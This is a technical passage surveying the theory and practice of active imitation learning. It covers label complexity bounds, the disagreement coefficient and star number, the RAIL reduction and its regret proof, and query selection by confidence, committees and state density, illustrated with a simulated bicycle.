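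Each batch of λ labels thus halves the worst error, so log₂(1/ε) batches reduce it from 1 to ε. CAL needs no more labels than this, because it also shrinks the region within each batch. For 1,000 evenly spaced thresholds, ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, the total is about 550 labels, after dividing δ among the ten batches. The passive formula ln(|Π|/δ)/ε gives 11,500. Both totals are guarantees that allow for bad luck, which is partly why 550 is so far above the average of 15.

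For an infinite class of VC dimension d, the bound is of order

d · θ(ε) · log(1/ε),

up to smaller logarithmic factors. The last factor counts the halvings, and d·θ(ε) is roughly the price of each. Passive learning needs on the order of d/ε labels. The coefficient can never exceed 1/ε, but if it gets that high, the bound for CAL is no better than the passive count.

The product of d and θ also appears in a lower bound, so it is not just a weakness of the proof. *Towards Fundamental Limits for Active Multi-distribution Learning* (2025) cites this earlier bound, of order d·θ for a single distribution, and adds one of order k·θ for a learner that must do well on k distributions at once. In the worst case, then, the number of labels needed grows with both the VC dimension and the number of distributions.

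### A narrow band

Rules with two cut-offs choose "right" only for leans between a and b. Their VC dimension is only one higher than that of thresholds. Suppose the acceptable error is 1 per cent and we divide the range of leans into 99 bands of equal probability, each slightly above 1 per cent. The demonstrator chooses "right" in one of these bands or in none.

A query inside a band reveals whether the demonstrator turns right there. If the answer is "left", the learner can rule out that band but learns nothing about the others. To have an even chance of finding a randomly placed band, it has to try about half of them. If the demonstrator never turns right, the learner has to check practically all 99 to be sure. In general, it needs about 1/ε labels, and choosing queries cleverly saves almost none of them. CAL doesn't help because its disagreement region still covers every band it hasn't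 tried.

If the demonstrator never turns right, every sufficiently narrow band is close to its policy, wherever the band lies. At every possible lean, some of these narrow bands disagree, so the coefficient θ(ε) is 1/ε.

Wide bands are much easier to learn. If a band contains a fraction w of the draws, the coefficient is at most the larger of 4 and 1/w. *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* (Dasgupta, 2005) describes a suitable method, in which the agent queries at random until one answer is "right" and then bisects to find each edge of the band. If the band holds a tenth of the draws, the random queries take about ten labels on average. With a pool of 1,000 draws, the two bisections add at most about twenty. The label count therefore depends on the demonstrator's policy as well as on the class. A demonstrator that acts normally except in one rare kind of emergency is probably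 closer to the narrow band than to the wide one.

Linear rules have the same difficulty in as few as two dimensions. Dasgupta places the draws on a circle and considers straight lines that each cut off a small arc. The arcs correspond to the bands, and the learner again needs about 1/ε labels. The bicycle policies of Judah and colleagues were also linear rules, so their finite dimension alone could not guarantee that active querying would need fewer labels.

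### Lower bounds for any querying rule

Dasgupta's lower bound implies that no other query rule would succeed where CAL fails in these examples. Suppose N alternative policies each differ from a central policy with probability greater than ε, and no two differ from it on the same state. Then every active learner that reaches error ε on all of these policies needs at least N labels for some of them, no matter how many unlabelled draws it has. This is because, if the central policy is the true one, each label rules out at most one alternative.

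Dasgupta also gives a more general measure, the splitting index ρ. The learner cannot finish while two policies that differ by more than ε both remain. A query ρ-splits the set of all such pairs if either answer would eliminate at least a fraction ρ of them. The index is 1/2 for thresholds and about ε for the narrow bands. If fewer than a fraction τ of draws provide a ρ-splitting query, any learner needs at least 1/ρ labels or 1/τ draws. Dasgupta's algorithm comes close to this bound, with about d/ρ labels, but it is far too slow to run in practice.

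The splitting index measures how much a query achieves, so it can reveal savings that CAL misses. *Activized Learning* notes that CAL is sometimes suboptimal for this reason. In one of Dasgupta's examples, most draws lie on a circle where each label removes one spoke of a star, but a few rare draws lie on a second circle that every candidate cuts in half. A learner that waits for the rare draws can bisect on the second circle and then on the first, using on the order of log(1/ε) labels in all. CAL instead asks about any draw on which the surviving candidates disagree, and may have used most of the 1/ε labels before the first rare draw arrives. In Foster and colleagues' "contrived" task, a state outside the demonstrator's usual path reveals its policy, so a learner that seeks out that state has a similar advantage.

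### The star number

*Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (Hanneke and Yang, 2014) turned the star into a general test for policy classes. The *star number* s is the largest number of states x₁, …, x_s for which the class contains a central policy and s alternatives, such that alternative i differs from the central policy on x_i and agrees with it on all the other listed states. If there is no largest number, s is infinite.

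The thresholds have star number 2. One alternative can change the action at only the nearest state to the left of the threshold, and another at only the nearest state to the right. Changing the action at any state further out would also change it at a nearer one. For bands of arbitrary width, s is infinite, because a narrow enough band can pick out any single state from any finite list.

Hanneke and Yang proved that, for the worst distribution and the worst demonstrator in the class, the number of labels needed is at least of order min(s, 1/ε) and at most of order s·log(1/ε). The count grows only logarithmically as ε falls if s is finite, but like 1/ε, as in passive learning, if s is infinite. They also showed that the worst-case disagreement coefficient equals min(s, 1/ε), and so does the inverse of the worst-case splitting index, apart from rounding.

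| Policy class | VC dimension | Star number | Worst-case labels as ε falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 1 | 2 | log(1/ε) |
| Band of any width | 2 | infinite | 1/ε |
| Band covering at least a fraction w of the scale, for small w | 2 | about 2/w | log(1/ε), times at most about 2/w |
| Linear rule in two dimensions | 3 | infinite | 1/ε |

The upper bound follows from a general version of the 2/n argument for thresholds, given in *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015). Among any n labelled draws, some subset of at most s draws determines the whole version space, as the two draws nearest the threshold do. The last draw needed a label only if it belongs to every such subset, so the probability of a query at draw n is at most s/n, and the expected number of labels over 1,000 draws is at most about 7.5·s.

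A finite star number can still be large when the VC dimension is small. *Actively Learning Halfspaces without Synthetic Data* (2025) uses *decision stumps*, which compare a single input with a threshold. With n inputs to choose from, their VC dimension grows only like log n, but their star number is 2n. Suppose a demonstrator has 1,000 sensor readings and reacts to only one extreme, high or low, of one reading. If each state shows one extreme reading, a label without a reaction rules out only one of the 2,000 possibilities. The number of labels needed does eventually grow like log(1/ε), but this helps little if the learner can request only a few hundred.

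These results are worst cases over all distributions, so active querying can still help on a given task when the star number is infinite. For example, linear rules through the origin in n dimensions have an infinite star number, but Cano and colleagues give a coefficient of only about √n when states are uniform on a sphere.

### When no policy fits every label

CAL is risky without realizability, because a single label can eliminate the best policy in the class. Cano and colleagues describe a more cautious method by Dasgupta, Hsu and Monteleoni. For each new state, it finds the policy with the fewest errors among those that choose "left" there, and does the same for "right". If one of these two policies has clearly fewer errors, the method infers that policy's choice as the label. Otherwise, it asks the demonstrator.

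Earlier general bounds for this case included the disagreement coefficient or a similar measure as a factor in their leading term, so they did not guarantee an improvement for every class. Hanneke (2025), in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning*, removed that factor. For every class, the leading term of the new bound is the passive one multiplied by a factor proportional to ν, the error rate of the best policy in the class. If ν is 5 per cent, the leading term is twenty times smaller, up to a constant.

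This does not help in the narrow-band case. The leading term dominates only when ε, the error allowed beyond that of the best policy, is much smaller than ν. Hanneke and Yang's lower bound for the same setting also has a term of order min(s, 1/ε), which remains even when ν is tiny.

### Choosing states that no draw has produced

So far the learner could only ask about states it had drawn, but it might do better if it could make up states to ask about. Wang and Dughmi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries*, compare the two kinds of learner. For linear rules in two dimensions, free choice reduces the worst case from 1/ε labels to log(1/ε). If the draws lie on a curve and each candidate line cuts off one of them, a point away from the curve can separate many candidates at once. Free choice makes no difference for bands on a line, because there are no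 points off the line to ask about. They also show that a natural extension of the star number does not predict which classes benefit, and conjecture what does.

Letting the agent query any state at all is less attractive when a human has to answer. The agent may invent a combination of lean, handlebar angle and speed that no bicycle can reach, and the rider may have no sensible answer. It would be better if the agent could get the same result by choosing from a large enough pool of states drawn in the ordinary way.

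*When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (Sharma, 2026) gives two conditions under which a learner of linear rules through the origin can query only states drawn from a distribution and still need few labels. Such rules depend only on a state's direction. First, no plane through the origin (or its higher-dimensional equivalent) can have positive probability. Second, every range of directions or its mirror image must have positive probability. If both conditions hold, the learner needs about n·log(1/ε) labels in n dimensions, up to logarithmic factors, which is nearly as few as if it could query any state. If either fails, there are distributions on which it needs about 1/ε labels, however many states it draws. A skilled rider's states may well violate the second condition, since such a rider hardly ever combines a large lean with the wrong handlebar angle.

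Even when both conditions hold, the learner may need an enormous pool. Sharma proves that in three or more dimensions, for any number of draws fixed in advance, some distribution satisfying both conditions still requires about 1/ε labels. A very large pool may be tolerable in speech recognition, where recordings cost almost nothing. It is a more serious problem in imitation, because the learner may need the demonstrator's help to reach the states it would draw.

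## Reducing sequential queries to ordinary active learning

CAL needs many unlabelled states from the distribution on which its errors will count. In imitation, that is the demonstrator's state distribution. Judah and colleagues assume that the learner can sample a state from it only by asking the demonstrator for an action at every step on the way to that state.

This rules out simply replacing the passive classifier in behaviour cloning with an active one. An active learner looks at roughly as many states as a passive learner would label. If each of the 1,000 draws in the threshold example were the fiftieth state of a demonstrator's episode, producing them would take about 50,000 labels, and it would hardly matter that CAL needs only 15 more.

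Judah and colleagues get around this by drawing states from a policy the learner already has, which takes simulator time but no labels. At first these are mostly the wrong states, so they have to prove that the states become the right ones. Their method is a *reduction*, which solves a new problem by repeatedly calling a solver for an old one. Here the solver can be any active learner for ordinary classification, and the number of labels it needs determines the number needed for imitation. As far as they know, nobody had compared the label complexities of active and passive imitation before.

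### One policy for each time step

Ross and Bagnell's *forward training* learns a separate policy for each time step, in order. The policy for step 1 trains on start states. The policy for step t trains on the states the learner reaches by running its first t − 1 policies from fresh start states. Ross and Bagnell did this so that each policy would train on the states it would later face. Judah and colleagues noticed that the learner can also generate these states without querying the demonstrator. They replaced the passive learner at each step with an active one, left the rest unchanged and called the method *active forward training*.

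The regret bound follows from the same argument as the classical bound for cloning. If the policy for each step errs with probability at most ε′ on the states the earlier policies lead to, a T-step episode contains an error with probability at most Tε′, and the regret is at most ε′T². If the demonstrator can recover quickly from any single mistake, the regret falls to the order of ε′T.

Let N_a(ε′, δ′, D) be the number of labels with which the active learner reaches error ε′ on state distribution D with probability at least 1 − δ′. All T policies have to succeed, so each gets a failure probability of δ/T, and the total is

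N_a(ε/T², δ/T, D₁) + … + N_a(ε/T², δ/T, D_T),

where D_t is the distribution of states at step t under the policies learned so far. If each term grows only like log(T²/ε), the sum is of order T·log(T²/ε), or about 920 in the example before factors for the policy class.

Active forward training can also be made to use no more labels than its passive counterpart. For each state drawn, CAL either queries the label or can already infer it, so it meets this limit if it stops after as many draws as the passive learner would label. This holds at every time step and therefore for the total. Better analysis of cloning has not changed the comparison. Foster and colleagues note that when each step has its own independent policy, the number of recorded episodes must grow with T² in the worst case, so T³ is still the right label count for passive learning.

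The drawback is needing T policies, one for each time step. The bicycle task would need 1,000 classifiers, each trained to balance from scratch, and none of them would apply at step 1,001.

### RAIL

For a single policy that works at every step, Judah and colleagues propose RAIL (Reduction-based Active Imitation Learning):

1. Start with any policy π₀.
2. In round k, run the previous policy π_{k−1} in the simulator and draw states from all time steps of its episodes. Let the active learner query the demonstrator about these states until it has a policy π_k with error at most ε′ on them.
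3. After T rounds, return π_T.

Each draw is the state at a random time step of a fresh run. Labels from one round do not carry over to the next.

Suppose π₀ always twists the handlebar left, so that the bicycle soon falls. In round 1, the learner asks about start states and about various stages of a fall to the left. Most of these answers are of little use, but π₁ now usually acts correctly at the start. The states at step 2 in round 2 are therefore mostly those the demonstrator would have reached, and π₂ learns what to do there. Each round adds at least one more step at which the learner usually acts correctly. A round will often add many steps, because an action that is right at step 2 is usually right in similar states later. Judah and colleagues expect a useful policy well before round T.

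### Proof of the regret bound

The proof tracks A_k, the probability that π_k chooses the demonstrator's action at all of the first k steps of a demonstrator's episode. The claim is that A_k is at least 1 − kTε′.

In round 1, the error rate of π₁, averaged over the T steps of π₀'s episodes, is at most ε′. The errors could all fall on the first step, making the error rate there as high as Tε′. Since every policy has the same start states, A₁ is at least 1 − Tε′.

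Now assume the claim for round k. Start π_k and the demonstrator in the same state and let the same random events happen to both. Two things can prevent π_{k+1} from agreeing with the demonstrator for k + 1 steps:

- π_k may depart from the demonstrator during the first k steps. By assumption, the probability of this is at most kTε′. If it doesn't happen, the two runs pass through the same first k + 1 states.
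- π_{k+1} may choose a wrong action in one of the first k + 1 states of π_k's run. Its error rates at the T steps of such runs average at most ε′, so they add up to at most Tε′, and the chance of an error within the first k + 1 steps cannot be larger than that.

If neither happens, π_{k+1} matches the demonstrator in k + 1 states that are also the demonstrator's own. A_{k+1} is therefore at least 1 − kTε′ − Tε′, which is the claim for round k + 1. (Judah and colleagues reach the same inequality through an imaginary environment in which every action has the effect of the action π_k would have taken.)

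After T rounds, the final policy matches a whole demonstrator's episode with probability at least 1 − T²ε′. A departure costs at most T, so the regret is at most

ε′T³.

The active learner fails in each round with probability at most δ/T, so the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. In the example, a regret of 1 requires ε′ to be one in a million. Each round then reduces the probability of full agreement by at most 1/10,000, so it is still at least 99 per cent after a hundred rounds.

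The bound has one more factor of T than the one for forward training because π_T has a small error on its predecessor's states but isn't guaranteed to have one on its own. If the rounds converged enough that π_T erred with probability at most ε′ on its own states, the argument for forward training would apply, and the regret would be at most ε′T². The proof also doesn't use recoverability, so it gives the same bound for a task in which every mistake is harmless as for the bicycle at its point of no return.

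### The label count

To reach a regret of ε, RAIL calls the active learner T times with accuracy ε/T³. If the policy class has finite VC dimension and the disagreement coefficient stays bounded on the state distribution of every round, each call needs on the order of log(T³/ε) labels, and the total is of order

T·log(T³/ε).

The table compares this with the alternatives for T = 100 and ε = 1. It leaves out factors for the policy class, δ and disagreement.

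| Method | Order of the label count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Passive, one state used per episode | T³/ε | 1,000,000 |
| Passive, whole episodes | T²/ε | 10,000 |
| Active forward training, favourable case | T·log(T²/ε) | 920 |
| RAIL, favourable case | T·log(T³/ε) | 1,400 |
| Active forward training, worst case | T³/ε | 1,000,000 |
| RAIL, worst case | T⁴/ε | 100,000,000 |

Judah and colleagues compared RAIL with the first row, the best passive bound they knew, which makes the saving about 700-fold. Comparing it with the whole-episode count instead reduces the saving to about sevenfold, which the omitted factors can easily cancel. With 1,000 candidate policies and δ = 0.01, the halving argument for CAL gives a guarantee of roughly 76,000·θ labels over all rounds, where θ is the disagreement coefficient. This is below the classical 11.5 million if θ is less than 150, but below the whole-episode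 figure of 115,000 only if θ is less than about 1.5, and even lean thresholds have a coefficient of 2.

That guarantee is loose, though. For lean thresholds, one can count CAL's queries directly, since the probability that it queries draw n is at most 2/n. A round of RAIL needs about 16 million draws to ensure an error below one in a million, and over that many draws CAL uses about 34 labels on average. A hundred rounds take about 3,400 labels, far fewer than 115,000. They also take 1.6 billion simulator runs, which the label count does not include.

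RAIL's main strength is that its label count grows slowly as the acceptable regret ε shrinks. If ε drops from 1 to 0.01, both passive counts rise a hundredfold, while RAIL's rises by a third. RAIL's advantage over the whole-episode count shrinks with longer episodes if the learner may always lose 1 per cent of the reward, so that ε is T/100. The whole-episode count is then 100·T and RAIL's is T·ln(100·T²). The ratio of the first to the second is about 7 at T = 100 and about 5 at T = 1,000, and it continues to fall as T grows.

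STAGGER, Li and Zhang's method of asking one randomly chosen question per episode, is a useful comparison because its bound holds without any condition on disagreement. If a mistake loses at most one point, STAGGER needs about 1,600 labels in the example, fewer than RAIL with thresholds. At a regret of 0.01, STAGGER needs 161,000 labels, while RAIL with thresholds needs about 4,400.

In the worst case, active learning needs as many labels in each round as passive learning does at the same accuracy. RAIL requires an accuracy of ε/T³ where cloning requires ε/T², so it then needs about T times as many labels as the passive method with which Judah and colleagues compare it. With 1,000 policies, that is about 1.6 billion labels, or 14,000 times the whole-episode count. This worst case could arise for a class of rules with two cut-offs if the band between them were narrow enough on the states of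 every round.

### Disagreement on states the learner happens to meet

Summaries of the theorem can easily omit the condition on the disagreement coefficient, and the conference version, *Active Imitation Learning via Reduction to I.I.D. Active Learning* (Judah, Fern and Dietterich, 2012), omitted it too. That version defined the active label count as one that suffices for any distribution of states, and gave it as log(1/ε) for realizable problems. No such count exists for bands of arbitrary width, although their VC dimension is only 2. The conference version also gives the passive count as T·log(T²/ε), which would mean that passive imitation needs fewer labels than RAIL. This is apparently a misprint, since the paper's own formulas lead to T³/ε. In the journal version, the label count takes the distribution as an explicit argument, and the exponential saving depends on the coefficient being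 finite for all the distributions that arise when RAIL runs.

The condition is demanding because the distributions come from imperfect policies and nobody knows them in advance. Suppose the demonstrator twists right only when the lean is between two cut-offs, and a tenth of the states it visits fall in this band. On the demonstrator's states, the coefficient is at most about 10. But an early policy might wobble through many different leans on the other side and enter the band at only one step in 10,000. The learner then has to ask about 10,000 questions in that round before it gets its first "right". It can't ignore the band, because the required error is one in a million.

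A finite star number removes this worry because it limits the coefficient on every distribution. Thresholds have a finite star number, but linear rules in two or more dimensions do not. For linear rules, Judah and colleagues cite the favourable case in which the rules pass through the origin and states are spread uniformly over a sphere. There is no reason to expect a bicycle simulator to produce such states. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) likewise describes exponential savings as typical only of fairly simple classes, such as linear ones, under favourable noise.

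*Activized Learning* calls a class "learnable at an exponential rate" if, for every target policy and every distribution, the label count grows no faster than some power of log(1/ε). This property is too weak for the reduction because the constants may differ from one distribution to the next. RAIL encounters up to T distributions, and without a common limit on the constants, the individual rates do not add up to a bound of order T·log(T³/ε). The learner also cannot tell beforehand how many labels a round will take.

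Finite VC dimension, the other condition on the class, only keeps the passive count finite in every round.

### Demonstrators that give more than one answer

The theorem assumes a deterministic demonstrator, and every step of the proof in which two policies "agree" depends on this assumption. CAL depends on it too, since one unusual answer would eliminate the policy the learner should keep. Judah and colleagues acknowledge that real demonstrators will often not be deterministic, and leave nondeterministic demonstrators to later work.

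In *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023), the learner tries to match the action that the demonstrator would choose most often in each state. It fits a model of the demonstrator's answer probabilities and estimates the *margin*, the gap in probability between the most probable answer and the runner-up. If the predicted margin is large compared with the remaining differences between plausible models, further answers are unlikely to change the learner's choice, so it acts without asking; otherwise, it asks the demonstrator.

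Their query bound includes the eluder dimension, which for noise-free labels is the length of the longest sequence of states in which no state's label is determined by the labels before it. For ordinary classification with independent draws, they can replace it with a form of the disagreement coefficient, which is never larger. The bound also counts the steps at which the margin is small, but only along the path that the demonstrator's most probable actions would produce. In driving, for example, a person may be confident on an ordinary road but have no clear idea what to do in a skid that only the learner gets into, and the steps in that skid don't add to this count.

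Sekhari and colleagues also construct a task with a noisy demonstrator in which any method that learns only from recordings needs on the order of 2^T episodes, even though one answer is always clearly more probable than the others. This is an extreme case, because the policy class can also grow exponentially with T. In a simulation of a cart balancing a pole, their selective learner matched learners that asked at every step, with far fewer queries.

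### When the class does not contain the demonstrator's policy

Realizability is a stronger assumption for RAIL than for cloning. A cloned policy only has to match the demonstrator in states the demonstrator visits. RAIL trains on states that its own early policies reach, so the policy class also has to reproduce the demonstrator's answers in states where a fall is unavoidable. A person may answer these queries more or less at random, because no action makes a difference. Judah and colleagues suggest letting the demonstrator reject a query as bad, but their theorem does not cover this reply.

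They do give an *agnostic* version of the theorem, which drops realizability. On each state distribution, some policy in the class comes closest to the demonstrator. Let ν be the error of this closest policy on the worst distribution that any policy in the class can produce. With an agnostic active learner in each round, the regret is at most

(ν + ε′)T³.

The proof is the same, with ν + ε′ in place of ε′, but the result is much less useful. At T = 100, the bound exceeds the largest possible loss of 100 points once ν is above one in 10,000. It guarantees a regret of at most 1 only if ν is below one in a million, which is very nearly realizability. The analogous passive bound grows with T² instead of T³. If the best policy disagrees with the demonstrator on 1 per cent of the training states, the disagreement adds between 1 and 100 points to DAgger's bound in the example and 10,000 to RAIL's.

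Better agnostic active learners do little to change this. Hanneke's improved bound for ordinary classification helps mainly when ε′ is much smaller than ν, and there is little reason to make ε′ that small in RAIL, since the regret bound would still be about νT³.

More recent work on the agnostic case builds on DAgger's online-learning argument instead of RAIL's. In *Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning*, Li and Zhang give a method with guarantees for any policy class, whereas earlier efficient methods for discrete actions covered only a few special classes. The learner keeps an ensemble of policies and trains each one on the demonstrator's labels mixed with randomly labelled examples, which keeps the ensemble from changing too much in response to the latest data. The method only needs a routine that finds the policy with the fewest errors on a given data set. However, the random examples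 must come from a distribution that covers the states of every policy in the class, and the learner needs access to this distribution from the start. The method requests labels for the states it samples and doesn't try to skip those whose labels it could predict.

### Never worse than passive

Judah and colleagues leave open whether there is an active method for single, stationary policies that never needs more labels than passive imitation and needs exponentially fewer in the best case. RAIL satisfies only the second condition.

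With a crude hedge, the learner never uses more than twice the passive label count. It runs RAIL with a label budget equal to the passive count, and if RAIL hasn't finished its rounds when the budget runs out, it starts again with cloning.

WARM-STAGGER, Li and Zhang's method, combines recordings with queries. Its regret is at most a constant times the smaller of two bounds, one for the recordings and one for the queries. However, the recordings' bound depends on a larger class, in which each time step may take its action from a different policy, and this can make the bound up to T times as large. Li and Zhang conjecture that this is an artefact of the proof. Both bounds on the number of labels grow like 1/ε, so neither gives the exponential saving.

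For a deterministic demonstrator whose policy is in the class, a simple method satisfies both conditions. The learner moves through the simulator and keeps a version space, as in CAL. When all surviving policies choose the same action, it takes that action without asking. Otherwise, it asks the demonstrator and takes the action in the answer. Either way, it takes the demonstrator's action, so every run is an episode of the demonstrator's policy. After n runs, it has the same version space as a passive learner with n fully labelled episodes and can return the same policy. It never uses more labels than the passive learner, because it asks at most once per step.

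The saving can be exponential. With lean thresholds, the 2/n argument for CAL applies to whole episodes as well as to single draws, so episode n requires a query with probability at most 2/n. Even if such an episode requires a label at all 100 steps, the expected total over the 1,152 episodes in the example is at most

100 × 2 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/1,152),

or about 1,500 labels. The passive learner needs 115,000 for the same guarantee. For any class with a finite star number s, the same argument works with s in place of 2, and the label count grows like s·T times the logarithm of the number of episodes.

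This method draws states from the demonstrator's own distribution. Under realizability, the learner can follow the demonstrator without asking at every step, because it can often work out the answer. Drawing states this way therefore takes fewer queries than was assumed. In *Reliable Active Apprenticeship Learning*, Hanneke, Yang and colleagues (2025) study learners that act without asking only when their action is guaranteed to be right. They give one that makes the fewest possible queries and prove that the eluder dimension of the policy class determines this number.

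RAIL is still more flexible, since it works with any active learner, including agnostic ones, while the version-space method needs exact realizability. If the demonstrator's policy is not in the class, all surviving policies may agree on a wrong action, and the run then leaves the demonstrator's path without the learner noticing. The question of Judah and colleagues still seems to be open for that case. They also ask what happens when the learner must act in a real environment instead of a simulator that restarts. Both RAIL and the version-space method begin every run from a fresh start state, and their proofs treat the runs as independent.

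## Confidence, committees and state density as signals to ask

The version-space method skips a query only if every surviving policy chooses the same action. Settles (2009), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, notes that finding the whole disagreement region takes a lot of computation and that practical learners approximate it. A single inconsistent answer can also leave the learner with no surviving policies. Working systems therefore tend to score each state by how doubtful its action seems and query the demonstrator where the score is high. These scores remain usable when no policy fits every label, but they don't guarantee that a skipped query was unnecessary.

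### A confidence threshold while acting

Many classifiers return a number along with each predicted action that expresses how strongly they favour it. Chernova and Veloso (2009), in *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy*, use this number to decide when to ask while the learner is performing the task. At each step, the learner acts on its own if two conditions hold:

- its confidence in the chosen action is above a threshold τ_conf
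- the distance from the present state to the nearest labelled state is below a threshold τ_dist.

If either condition fails, the learner pauses, asks the demonstrator for a label, retrains and takes the labeled action. At the start it has no classifier, so it asks at every step.

The distance condition makes the agent ask for a label in unfamiliar states, where confidence can be unreliable. If the labelled states form a ring, for example, many classifiers are most confident in the empty middle. Chernova and Veloso set the threshold τ_dist to three times the average distance between a labelled state and its nearest labelled neighbour.

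The confidence condition covers states where different actions are hard to tell apart. To set τ_conf, the learner holds back some of its labelled states, trains on the rest and looks at the held-back states that it gets wrong. Each decision boundary i has its own threshold, which is the average confidence of the errors made there:

τ_i = (sum of the confidences over M_i) / |M_i|,

where M_i is the set of held-back states that boundary i misclassifies. Suppose the bicycle learner wrongly answers "right" in three held-back states, with confidences of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.80. From then on, it asks whenever it favours "right" with a confidence of 0.65 or less. If it makes no errors on the held-back states, the threshold is zero and low confidence never triggers a query.

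Chernova and Veloso tested the method on a simulated highway with three traffic lanes and two shoulders. The learner's car moves at a fixed 60 mph among slower cars and can only stay in its lane or move one lane to either side. All methods began with the same 300 labels, from about a minute of the demonstrator's driving, and the table includes these labels.

| How the labels were chosen | Labels in total | Test time in contact with another car |
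|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator picks what to show | 1,300 | 2.7% |
| Learner asks, one hand-picked threshold | 1,008 | 3.8% |
| Learner asks, one threshold per boundary | 504 | 1.9% |
| Demonstrator corrects mistakes | 547 | 0% |
| Learner asks and demonstrator corrects | 703 | 0% |

Calculating a separate threshold for each boundary halved the number of labels compared with the best single threshold. However, the learner still hit other cars when merging because it was confident in some wrong actions, and no confidence rule would make it ask about those. The demonstrator's corrections eliminated these collisions. A correction labels the earlier state in which the learner made the bad choice, not the state in which the cars collide.

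Corrections alone needed fewer labels than the combined method, but the demonstrator had to watch constantly and the car collided 278 times during training instead of 188. The only demonstrator was one of the two researchers, so small differences in label counts are weak evidence that one method needs fewer labels than another.

With this method, the learner can also keep asking for labels indefinitely. A demonstrator driving on an empty road may steer left around an obstacle one time and right the next. These conflicting labels leave the learner's confidence low, so it continues to ask even though either direction is fine. In a 2008 extension, Chernova and Veloso had the learner detect regions of the state space with such conflicts and represent both actions as acceptable.

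### Committee votes

Low confidence can mean that the learner has too little data, or that it has enough data and the possible answers are almost equally likely. *Committee-Based Sample Selection For Probabilistic Classifiers* (Argamon-Engelson and Dagan, 1999) illustrates the difference with a coin that lands heads 55 per cent of the time. A model that has learned this always predicts heads and is wrong in 45 per cent of cases. Its confidence is low, but more flips will not improve its predictions.

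A *committee* of several models, all plausible given the labels so far, can separate the two cases. If the members' estimates of the probability of heads range from 0.55 to 0.60, they all predict heads and there is no need to ask. If the estimates range from 0.45 to 0.55, some members predict heads and others tails, and more flips could show which prediction is better.

This approach is *query by committee*. In a simple version for noise-free labels, the learner draws two policies at random from the version space and asks the demonstrator for a label if they disagree. Two random policies are most likely to disagree where the version space splits into similar halves, whereas CAL would ask even if only one surviving policy in a million disagreed with the rest. Argamon-Engelson and Dagan cite a proof by Freund and colleagues that, under some assumptions, query by committee needs exponentially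 fewer labels than random selection.

Larger committees need a measure of disagreement. The usual one is *vote entropy*, from Dagan and Engelson, in *Committee-Based Sampling for Training Probabilistic Classifiers*. For a state s, let V(a, s) be the number of the k members that vote for action a, and let |A| be the number of available actions. The vote entropy, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, is

D(s) = −(1 / log min(k, |A|)) · Σ_a (V(a, s)/k) · log(V(a, s)/k).

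With five members and two actions, a unanimous vote scores 0, a 4–1 vote scores 0.72 and a 3–2 vote scores 0.97.

Argamon-Engelson and Dagan tested committees on labelling words in English sentences by part of speech. To reach 92.6 per cent accuracy on ambiguous words, a learner that took every sentence in turn needed labels for 98,000 such words. Committee methods needed between 18,000 and 25,000, and a committee of two did about as well as a committee of five.

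Committee members can be drawn from a probability distribution over models, but such a distribution isn't available for every kind of classifier. A more general technique is *bagging*, which trains each member on its own random sample of the labels, drawn with replacement, so some labels occur more than once and others not at all. If the prediction for a state depends on one or two labels, members that lack them will tend to vote differently from those that have them.

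A unanimous vote in a small committee is weak evidence that all plausible policies agree. If 10 per cent of the plausible policies would choose a different action from the rest in some state, five policies drawn at random will all vote with the majority 59 per cent of the time. The learner then sees no disagreement in a state where CAL would have asked for a label.

### Streams, pools and state density

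The confidence rule and CAL both work on a *stream* of states, where the learner meets one state at a time and must either ask about it immediately or skip it. In a *pool*, the learner first collects many unlabelled states, then compares them and asks about the best one.

Stream-based querying suits a learner that is already performing the task, since it asks about the state it is in. Chernova and Veloso assume that the learner can pause while it waits for the answer, which is possible on a simulated bicycle but not on a real one. The learner also needs a threshold for deciding when to ask, because it doesn't know whether a better question will come up later. Choosing questions from a pool of states removes the need for a threshold but requires a source of states, which in active imitation is the simulator.

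The choice also affects how common the queried states are. In a stream, common states get more chances to trigger a query. A learner that searches a pool for the highest vote entropy may instead pick an *outlier*, a state that splits the committee but resembles almost no other state. Labeling an outlier does little for the learner's accuracy on other states.

McCallum and Nigam, in *Employing EM and Pool-Based Active Learning for Text Classification*, corrected for this by multiplying disagreement by *density*, an estimate of how common similar examples are in the pool. Their changes to query by committee reduced the number of labelled documents needed to less than two-thirds of what earlier committee methods had required. Settles gives a general form of the score:

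(doubt about s) × (average similarity of s to the pool)^β,

where β sets how much density matters. At β = 0, only doubt counts.

Suppose a committee splits 3 to 2 on a steep lean shortly before a fall, and 4 to 1 on a slight lean. If 1 per cent of the pool resembles the steep lean and 10 per cent resembles the slight one, their scores at β = 1 are about 0.01 and 0.07, so the learner asks about the slight lean, although the committee disagrees less about it.

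Density weighting can still be necessary when examples arrive in a stream. McCallum and Nigam found that selecting documents from a stream by vote entropy was worse than labelling every document. Argamon-Engelson and Dagan suspect that most documents in such a collection are unusual in one way or another, so even a stream yields mainly outliers.

### RAIL-DA

Judah and colleagues combined a simulated pool, a committee and density weighting in RAIL-DA ("DA" stands for data aggregation), a practical version of RAIL. It starts with a few labelled states, as many as the classifier needs to train at all, and repeats these steps:

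1. Draw five random samples, with replacement, from all the labels so far and train a policy on each.
2. Run each of the five policies once in the simulator and put all the states they visit into a pool.
3. Train a committee of five policies in the same way and compute the vote entropy of each state in the pool.
4. Estimate the density of each state by sorting the pool into bins of similar states.
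5. Query the state with the highest product of vote entropy and density, and add the label to the data.

When the label budget runs out, the learner trains its final policy on all the labels.

RAIL, by contrast, fills its pool from a single policy, asks as many questions per round as its active learner requires, and discards the labels after each round. RAIL's theorem relies on this structure, and Judah and colleagues leave the analysis of RAIL-DA to later work.

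Running five policies instead of one makes the pool more useful. Suppose that every episode has the same start state and that actions have predictable effects. The start state then appears in all five runs. If four policies agree on the first action, the state it leads to appears four times. Later, the runs diverge and most states appear only once. Density is therefore highest near the start, where the policies are most likely to be on the demonstrator's path. The high-density region extends further from the start as the policies improve, much as agreement does in the proof for RAIL.

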